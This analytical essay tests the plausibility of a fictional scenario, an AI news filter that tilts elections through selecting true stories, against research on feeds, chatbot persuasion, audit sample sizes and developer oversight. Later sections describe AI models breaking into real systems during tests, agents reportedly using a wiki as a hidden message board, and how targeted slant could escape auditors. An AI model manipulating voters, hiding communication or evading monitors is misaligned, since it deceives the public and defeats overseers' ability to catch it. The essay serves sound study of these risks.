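Suppose a candidate once repaid a loan late. If a news service reports that the candidate stole the money, a fact-checker can show that the report is false. The service could instead use selection, emphasis or framing, none of which requires a false statement. Selection means choosing which true stories people see, such as reporting the late payment but not the twenty loans the candidate repaid on time. Emphasis means choosing how prominently and how often a story appears. Framing means choosing the words and context, such as whether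 the candidate "missed a payment" or "failed to honour a debt".

The filter uses selection when it keeps bad news about Murpt from spreading, and emphasis when it makes minor scandals look major. It could also use framing, because Face News rewords each article in a style the reader enjoys, though Hutchins never says that the rewording favours Murpt. Fact-checkers examine statements, so they have nothing to examine when the filter withholds an article.

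An invented example shows how misleading a selection can be. A reader starts with even odds that a candidate is dishonest, and believes that 60% of the news about a dishonest candidate is unfavourable, compared with 40% for an honest one. Each unfavourable story should then multiply the odds of dishonesty by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each favourable story should divide them by 1.5. After ten stories of each kind, the odds are still even. If the filter instead picks sixteen unfavourable stories and four favourable ones, the odds become 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. The stories are all true and the reader's arithmetic is correct, but the reader has mistaken the twenty stories for a fair sample of the news.

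Real readers are far harder to persuade than this hypothetical one. They have loyalties, forget what they read, and pay little attention to politics, so only experiments can show how much a selection of true stories changes their opinions.

### The vaccine stories that fact-checkers left alone

Some of the best evidence on accurate but misleading news comes from the first months of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, studied whether false stories were to blame for low uptake. They treated a story's impact as a combination of how many people see it and how much it changes the minds of those who do.

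They measured the second part in experiments with 18,725 participants. According to CIDRAP's news report *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, people read headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook between January and March 2021, then weighted each link by its views.

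Seeing false claims lowered people's intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. Unflagged stories suggesting that vaccines were harmful, many of them from respected news outlets, received hundreds of millions of views. The researchers estimated that the unflagged stories lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged ones, a 46-fold difference.

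A Chicago Tribune article reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, and it received over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The supply of such stories is practically unlimited. About 0.9% of Americans die in an ordinary year, so among any 100 million people, roughly 35,000 will die in any two weeks, whatever medicine they have just taken. An editor who wanted to frighten people could report one of these deaths every hour without making anything up.

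By these estimates, removing every flagged link would have prevented only about 2% of the combined effect. Hutchins's filter could have removed them all and scored perfectly on fake news while leaving nearly all the damage in place.

These figures are predictions from a survey, though, and people who report a lower intention to get vaccinated after reading a headline may still get vaccinated. Some unflagged stories may also be inaccurate, since fact-checkers can't check everything. In early 2021 many people were still undecided about a new vaccine, whereas most voters in a presidential election already favor a party. But nobody chose these stories to put people off vaccines, and a system that selected stories for that purpose could presumably have had a larger effect.

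### What happens when researchers change the feed

The most famous experiment on feeds found no significant effect on political opinion. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to feeds that showed the newest posts first. The users spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed considerably. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet over three months their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

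Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's usual ranking during the experiment, to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues, who had not reported these changes, had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. That result could give the impression that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. Using separate data on views of more than a thousand news outlets, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while the emergency changes were in place. They concluded that these temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

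The correction is itself uncertain, because the two periods overlap only partly and the public doesn't know when most of the changes took effect. It also mainly concerns what people saw, and gives no direct reason to think that attitudes would have moved under normal ranking. But it does mean that the study compared a chronological feed with one that Meta had specially cleaned up. The episode is relevant to Hutchins's story because Facebook apparently reduced the share of untrustworthy news by about a quarter within weeks by adjusting its ranking, and outsiders could not see exactly how.

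The null result also may not carry over to Face News, because the experiment changed only the participants' own feeds and not those of their friends and relatives. Face News would change what everyone around a reader was reading and talking about as well.

#### Turning an algorithm on

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both leaving one and switching to one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay there for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, which was the default, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one.

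Among the 1,206, those assigned to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Difference, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
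| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 |

The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be very small or quite large. People's party identification and their relative warmth towards the two parties did not change measurably. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

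Switching off X's algorithmic feed made no significant difference to the political attitudes of the 3,759 people who started on it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and in 2023 it showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Some users followed the activists they saw there. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts someone follows, so these users kept seeing the activists' posts after they switched to it.

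The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had started the study on that setting. Those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not. This could also explain the null result at Meta, since people who leave an algorithm after years of using it are still affected by it.

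It may not be the whole explanation, because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default and may respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

If that explanation is right, turning off Hutchins's filter would not immediately undo its influence, because readers would keep the sources and interests they had picked up from it. However, the experiment did not test a truthful feed. Nobody checked the posts for accuracy, and X demoted news organisations, whereas Face News would replace them with something more accurate.

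#### Moving a few posts

Switching between two complete feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the order of political posts in a person's X feed. Their browser extension intercepted the feed, had a language model score those posts, and reordered them before they appeared on screen. The model checked for eight kinds of hostile content, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked any post that contained at least four.

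The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days during the 2024 election campaign. For the first three days, the extension left the feeds unchanged. For the next seven, it pushed the marked posts far down the page for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while comparison groups saw their normal feeds. The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the average by 2.1 points, and seeing more of them lowered it by 2.5. The researchers estimated that each change equalled about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility.

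The experiment inserted only about 11 posts a day on average. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the changes had no significant effect on how much people used the site, reposted or liked. A company watching its usual engagement figures would probably have missed the change in its users' feelings.

Piccardi and colleagues come closest to testing the filter's method, because their extension only rearranged what other people had posted. However, a two-degree change in warmth does not show that people would vote differently. The extra anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling also no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment.

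### Persuasion by chatbots

Face News writes as well as selects, and language models can write persuasively. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which messages written by AI changed people's attitudes even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

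A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, which is the more relevant number for a newspaper. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Supplying a lot of information worked best. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values worked less well. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

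Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results suggest that the profile the filter keeps of every user in Hutchins's story would make its messages little more persuasive. But in these studies the researchers had already decided which issue to argue about and with whom. The filter could use its profiles to find undecided voters and work out which true story about the opponent would bother each of them most.

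#### Does persuasion need falsehoods?

The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on facts, and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

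The evidence suggests that the chatbots' false claims were mostly a by-product and not what persuaded people, so a filter that printed only true stories would not be much weaker for lacking them. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims had no detectable advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce many facts seems to run short of good ones and then make false claims.

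So using only true stories would weaken the filter, but perhaps not by much. The most persuasive combination made about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. Dropping those, at 0.3 points each, would reduce its effect from 15.9 points to about 14. This estimate is crude because 0.3 is an average association, not a measured effect of each claim. The loss would also be smaller for a subject with many real facts to draw on, such as, usually, a politician's long public career.

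AI systems told to be truthful can also mislead people unintentionally. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three countries. According to Science News, the chatbots moved potential voters towards the candidate they had liked less, including in the weeks before the contest between Trump and Kamala Harris. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) said models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" because their knowledge is better on some subjects than others. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but readers of Face News do not. This may have put participants on their guard, so the effect on unsuspecting readers could be larger. But people who agree to a political discussion pay more attention than people skimming the news, so the effect could also be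 smaller.

#### Against expert humans, and months later

By 2026, AI was better at changing opinions in text conversations than the best human persuaders researchers could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition between AI systems and members of the public, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with about 13 for AI. Forty-three of the debaters tried again after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still lost.

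Human persuaders matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. How strongly people suspected the other party of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. It is reassuring that about 85% of the AI effect had disappeared, but remarkable that a single chat of about 15 minutes left any trace after so long. If the effect had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month of the 2025 study, only about 1% would have remained after five months and almost none after ten. The two studies used different models and issues,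 but the comparison suggests that most of a shift in opinion fades quickly and a small part persists.

In a separate test, AI and the fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the fundraisers did. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on giving.

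### How many votes would it take?

If Murpt's opponent leads by 505 votes to 495 in an election with 1,000 voters, the margin is one percentage point. If five of the opponent's supporters switch to Murpt, the result is a tie, and a sixth switch makes Murpt president. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, because the opponent loses one and Murpt gains one. Reversing a one-point margin therefore requires just over 0.5% of voters to switch.

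The filter can only persuade people it reaches. If m is the margin and r is the proportion of voters who read Face News, the filter has to switch slightly more than m ÷ 2r of its readers:

| Margin to reverse | 20% of voters reached | 60% reached | 90% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5% of readers | 0.83% | 0.56% |
| 2 points | 5% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 4 points | 10% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 10 points | 25% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

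If the margin is one point and the filter reaches 60% of voters, it would have to switch the votes of about one in 120 readers, or about one in 60 of the readers who support the opponent. Persuading the opponent's supporters to stay home instead would take twice as many people, because each abstention removes one vote from the opponent without adding one to the other candidate.

These numbers are small, but elections can be this close. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each. None of the experiments on feeds counted switched votes, though, so their results have to be converted into votes, and the estimate depends heavily on how many voters are near the middle.

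Suppose each reader's preference is a number from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 votes for Murpt. If readers are spread evenly, 1% of them are at each point, and shifting everyone by 0.83 points moves enough of them past 50. If most people are firmly on one side or the other and only 0.3% are at each point near the middle, the filter has to shift everyone by about 2.8 points. The two-degree changes that Piccardi and colleagues produced in a week, and the 1.9 points that remained months after one conversation with an AI, both fall between these thresholds. Effects of that size could therefore swing an electorate with many undecided voters, but might not swing a sharply divided one.

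Even this comparison probably overstates the filter's effect, because it assumes that a preference between candidates moves as easily as an opinion on a policy. Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's algorithm changed what people thought about the investigations into Trump but did not change their party loyalties. Still, if one in six of the people whose view of the investigations changed had also changed their vote, about 0.9% of those exposed would have voted differently. Gauthier and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the 2020 election. Their reported votes moved slightly away from Trump, but the effect missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

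#### Fading and repetition

Fading matters less for a newspaper than for a single conversation, because a newspaper reaches its readers again every day. Suppose the filter moves its readers by one point a month and 40% of any shift survives to the following month. The total then approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …, which is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 points. That would be enough for the evenly spread electorate, but the divided one would require a monthly push of about 1.7 points instead of one. The filter could also save its strongest material for the last week before the vote, when readers would have little time to forget it.

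It is unknown whether repeated pushes add up in this way. Readers might get used to them, or might already have accepted all they were willing to accept. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions their 2026 experiments left open.

#### Uncertain elections and rival campaigns

Tipping a close election is much easier than choosing presidents reliably, because the filter would not know the margin in advance. Suppose its best forecast has Murpt losing by one point, with a typical error of three points either way. Murpt then has about a 37% chance of winning. Switching 0.5% of voters would raise this to 50%. To raise it to 84%, the filter would have to switch 2% of all voters, or 3.3% of its readers if it reaches 60% of voters.

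Opponents would also campaign to move readers back, and campaigns of similar strength tend to cancel each other out. Rivals in 2026 can use persuasive AI of their own. They could also attack the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased, so convincing voters that Face News was partisan might reduce its influence.

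The filter's advantage is that it controls how many people see the rival's reply. Hackenburg and colleagues note that content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each of them. The vaccine stories illustrate this. A campaign with better arguments could still lose if they reached a tenth as many people. This makes the usual comparison with political advertising misleading, because the company that sells advertising space doesn't normally want one of the candidates to win.

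This evidence makes Hutchins's premise believable for a close election and a widely read filter, but in the story Murpt wins "easily". Turning a narrow defeat into a comfortable victory of, say, nine points would mean switching 5% of all voters, or more than 8% of the filter's readers. The experiments on feeds come nowhere near showing an effect that large on votes. Murpt's win in the primary is easier to believe. Every candidate there belongs to the same party, so the party loyalty that survived seven weeks on X would not protect Murpt's rivals, and an obscure candidate gains a great deal from being seen.

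### Does the story need Murpt?

One commenter imagined the security product Fasecure spreading slowly from state to state. In that version, Face News only needs to be useful and popular with a strong majority, as Google is, and hardly anyone raises a fuss. Elon Musk tweets some concerns but is too busy with Mars to do more. Worried computer scientists remember what happened to earlier critics after famous academics ridiculed them, and mostly keep quiet.

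This means the filter now only has to stop one subject from becoming important to people, rather than get an unsuitable person elected or change anyone's vote. That is probably easier, because voters have strong feelings about candidates and very few about the procurement of security software. The best evidence is the experiment on X, in which users' priorities shifted towards the issues their new feed covered more heavily while their party loyalties did not change. However, nobody in that experiment was trying to hide an issue, and a neglected subject can return to the news overnight if something goes badly wrong.

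Removing Murpt from the scenario makes the takeover harder. In the original, Murpt's executive orders push Fasecure into government systems before officials have much chance to examine it. Without those orders, each agency and state decides for itself, and any of them could ask awkward questions, test a competing product or wait to see how the others get on. The filter would need less influence over voters, but it would need more time and a product good enough to win over one buyer after another.

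## Whether one filter could reach most readers without being caught

The more voters the filter reaches, the smaller the share of its readers it has to sway to tip an election. Hutchins gives Face News a very large audience, drawn from supporters of every party, and also assumes that nobody can prove it is biased. These two assumptions are in tension, because the more people depend on a news service, the more reason researchers, regulators and competitors have to examine it.

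### Who selects the news in 2026

No single system chooses most people's news, but ranking systems now choose a great deal of it. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers about 97,500 people in 48 markets. For the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news:

| Source of news | Proportion who use it | What chooses the stories |
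|---|---|---|
| Social media and video networks | 54% | Mostly ranking systems |
| Television | 52% | Editors |
| News organisations' own sites and apps | 51% | Mostly editors |
| AI chatbots | 10% | A language model, in answer to a question |

Facebook is the biggest platform for news, at 43%, followed by YouTube at 34%, Instagram at 26% and TikTok at 20%. Someone who reads the news on both Facebook and Instagram may think of them as separate sources, but Meta owns both and runs their feeds. Most people combine different kinds of sources, though, and only 12% get their news from social media and video networks alone.

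X's main feed is built most like the filter in the story. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported in January 2026 that X ranks the feed with software adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Hutchins's filter also ranks posts with a language model, but it is meant to reduce fake news, while X's model orders posts by a weighted combination of the reactions it predicts from each user.

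For now, chatbots are a less likely route to a mass audience. Their use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 1% of people call AI their main news source. People who use chatbots for news tend to be keen readers with many other sources. A third of them use chatbots for the filter's original purpose, judging whether a news source is reliable.

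Google has been cautious about summarising news with AI. It mostly turns off AI Overviews for searches about breaking stories and shows links to news reports instead, although it does summarise answers to background questions. Other products look more like Face News. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which does research overnight and gives each user personalised updates in the morning, based partly on their past chats. Google Discover shows people a personalised mix of news, older articles and videos on their phones without their having to search.

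These companies can change what people read by adjusting a feed. The chief executive of Reach, a British newspaper publisher, told investors that traffic from Google Discover had fallen by 46% in half a year as Google favoured videos and users' own posts. Use of Facebook for news had been declining, but it grew again after what Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, describes as an algorithm change that made publishers' content more prominent. The Reuters Institute says only that Meta's decision to show more news probably had an effect. If it did, one company's decision changed how many people in dozens of countries saw news.

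#### Facebook stopped paying fact-checkers

Hutchins's story starts with Facebook installing a powerful new system to eliminate fake news. In January 2025 Meta did nearly the opposite when it announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The programme closed that April. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which lets users write corrections and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

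This makes the objective in the story less plausible than it was in 2022. A company that has just stopped paying people to check facts seems unlikely to give an AI sweeping powers to do it. But Meta still ranks everybody's feed, and a system that ranks for engagement could also learn to change its readers.

There is also still demand for something like Face News. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 62% of people were worried about telling real from fake news online, up four points from a year earlier. People who prefer news that doesn't take sides outnumbered those who prefer news that shares their views by more than two to one. Winning their trust would be difficult. Only 25% of Americans, and 15% of those on the political right, trust most news most of the time. A guarantee that Facebook had checked the facts would probably reassure fewer people than Hutchins assumes.

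### Would rivals get in the way?

The commenter who said that the real world has more actors made a reasonable objection. Fox News would fight to keep its audience, and the party that was losing elections would hire people to find out why. The commenter who proposed doing without Murpt also doubted that Face News would replace its competitors in every political camp, but thought it would be enough for Face News to be as widely liked as Google.

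A filter is weaker if people like it but also get news elsewhere. The invented reader from the discussion of true stories saw sixteen unfavourable stories and four favourable ones, and ended up with odds of about 130 to 1 that a candidate was dishonest. Suppose the filter now supplies only half of the twenty stories, eight unfavourable and two favourable, and the other ten come from elsewhere and are evenly divided. The odds are then 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. The competing sources have removed most of the effect, but the reader would still be badly misled.

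Competitors do much more damage to a filter that hides news than to one that exaggerates it. The filter can make a small scandal look large by showing it often in its own feed. But to keep a serious scandal about Murpt from spreading, it has to stop people from hearing about it anywhere. One television report could undo months of omission, and about half of the people in the survey still watch television news. So the second commenter's reply successfully defends the part of the plot in which minor scandals hurt Murpt's opponent, but not the part in which bad news about Murpt never makes the headlines.

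#### Competitors with the same blind spots

Rivals are a weaker safeguard if they all use the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyzed a theoretical case in which two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own imperfect evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. Each may do better by choosing the algorithm, yet both can end up with worse employees on average than if neither had used it. This can happen because the firm that picks second takes the next name on the same flawed list instead of getting an independent evaluation.

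News services could have a similar problem. Suppose each of five services has a 10% chance of overlooking an important story. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on the same model's judgement, the chance is 1 in 10.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models chose among them at random, they would agree 33% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

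These are mistakes on tests and hiring tasks, and models can make the same mistakes without working together. The story requires a common purpose, which is more plausible if many products run copies of one model than if several models happen to have similar weaknesses. But shared errors make a bias harder to find, because people often judge whether a newspaper is slanted by comparing it with others, and they would see no difference if every service leaned the same way.

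### How many stories would an auditor have to check?

Suppose an auditor takes one sample of stories about a candidate from Face News and another from a source the auditor considers neutral. In the neutral source, 50% of the stories are unfavourable. The auditor wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and that detects a real difference 80% of the time. The standard formula for the size of each sample is

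n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true proportions of unfavourable stories in the two sources. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% rate of false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the difference is squared, halving the tilt roughly quadruples the work:

| Unfavourable stories in Face News | Stories needed in each sample |
|---|---|
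| 51% | about 39,200 |
| 52% | about 9,800 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 60% | about 385 |

Someone also has to decide whether each story is unfavourable. If they mislabel 10% of the unfavourable stories and 10% of the others, a one-point tilt looks like 0.8 points, and the auditor needs about 61,000 stories per sample to detect it.

A tilt this small would have little effect on the invented reader. If 51% of the stories are unfavourable, the reader's odds after twenty typical stories are only about 1.2 to 1. A tilt big enough to mislead that reader badly would be visible in a few hundred stories. The scenario's claim that nobody could prove a bias would therefore be doubtful if the filter treated everybody alike.

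The filter keeps a profile of every user, though, and could give slanted news only to the readers most likely to change their minds. Suppose 3% of readers get 60% unfavourable stories and the rest get 50%. The average is then 50.3%, and an auditor sampling from all readers would need about 436,000 stories in each sample to detect the slant, compared with 385 if the auditor knew which readers to look at. The chatbot that gave harmful encouragement only to gullible users shows that language models can learn to be selective in this way.

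Targeting so few people also makes it harder to change an election result. If Face News reaches 60% of voters, the filter would have to change the votes of more than a quarter of the targeted readers to reverse a one-point margin. It could target more people, but it would then be easier to catch.

#### Getting hold of the data

Gauthier and colleagues showed that outsiders can audit a feed without the platform's help. For their experiment on X, they paid participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, which gives about 60,000 posts for each version.

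That looks like enough to detect a one-point tilt, but posts in the same person's feed tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between them were 0.05, each person's 100 posts would contain about as much information as 17 independent ones, and all 60,000 posts about as much as 10,000. That would be enough to detect a two-point tilt. Only some posts are about politics, so the smallest detectable tilt would be larger still. Gauthier and colleagues could detect the differences on X because they were much larger than this.

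Their work also took time. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, and a presidential election took place before *Nature* received the paper in December 2024. *Nature* published it in February 2026. A similar audit of Face News could succeed and still come too late to affect Murpt's victory.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers in Europe a legal right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must let qualified researchers collect public information, such as posts. To get internal data, researchers apply to a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and need it to study a "systemic risk", which can include a threat to elections. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because sharing the data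 would expose trade secrets.

Internal data could reveal targeting that an outside sample would miss, but the system for requesting it is new and platforms have been slow to cooperate. The detailed rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025, three years after the Act became law. That month the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get even public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The Act also covers only risks in the EU, so a filter that slanted the news for undecided voters in Pennsylvania might leave no trace in the data European researchers could request.

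Publishing the software would not be enough to show whether a filter is biased either. Musk promised in January 2026 to release the code behind X's feed, and the company did so ten days later. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, explains why this revealed so little. X left out the training data, the final model and the weights that determine how much each predicted reaction counts. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, says that earlier versions of the code openly contained a preference for Musk's posts. Any such preference would now be in the numbers inside the trained model, where nobody can read it directly.

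### Whose bias is it?

Suppose an auditor proves that Face News shows too many unfavourable stories about Murpt's opponent. Any of several causes could produce the same excess. Readers may click on those stories more often. Journalists may have written more of them, perhaps because the opponent has done more things wrong. An employee may have changed the settings, or the filter may be pursuing a plan of its own.

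X is a good example of the difficulty. Gauthier and colleagues found that its algorithm promoted conservative posts. Many people would see Musk's influence in that, but the researchers also cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company. Wiedemann's explanation is that the model has learned that anger gets attention and that populists are good at provoking it. If this is right, the feed could lean to the right without anyone having set it to, although Wiedemann offers this as expert opinion and has not tested the model.

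An auditor could look for signs of a purpose by checking which readers' news is tilted most. A tilt caused by clicks should be greatest among people who enjoy political scandals, while one intended to win an election should be greatest among undecided voters in close states. But a human campaign manager would choose the same voters, so the auditor could not tell from this whether a person or a machine had planned the tilt.

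On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated things, including a baseball player's salary. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. The company did not name the person, but promised to publish the instructions and have staff monitor the chatbot at all hours.

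The Grok episode shows that the public can catch a clumsy manipulation almost immediately. It is weak evidence about careful ones, because nobody needs statistics to see that South African politics has nothing to do with baseball. An instruction to choose the less flattering of two equally relevant stories would have produced normal-looking answers. The cause was also unusually easy to trace, because the instructions were in plain English and xAI could tell when they had changed. If a model acquires a bias in training, there may be no single edit to find.

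### Would the developers know?

Facebook's own engineers would have data that the outside auditors lack, including user profiles and a record of every feed. The best recent evidence on whether developers notice such problems comes from companies that make language models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. Its reasons include experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Hutchins's filter would have this situational kind of misalignment, since it reports accurately on everything and causes trouble only through what it selects, above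 all at election time.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version of the report made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

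Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers worked only from the company's own report. Their conclusion gives little reassurance about the filter in the story, which is dangerous because it is so capable. If a system is thought safe mainly because its abilities are limited, each improvement in those abilities weakens the case for its safety.

Developers can also miss things in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic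 found it only in August, when staff collecting transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found no further incidents as serious as the four. The search was thorough, but it depended on knowing what to look for, in this case the internet addresses that a break-in leaves in the transcript. A slanted selection of true stories leaves nothing so distinctive, so Facebook would have to suspect the filter before it thought to run the right test. If Facebook used the filter's own model to review the records, as Anthropic used Claude, the reviewer might have the same problem as the filter.

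Even with complete transcripts, people can disagree about the cause. According to a critic's list summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the incidents on the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from this explanation. The error explains how Claude could reach the internet, but doesn't by itself explain why Claude went on to break into systems there.

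A company might also find a problem and keep quiet. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it as a message board. Facebook would have a stronger motive for silence, because in the story the filter earns it billions.

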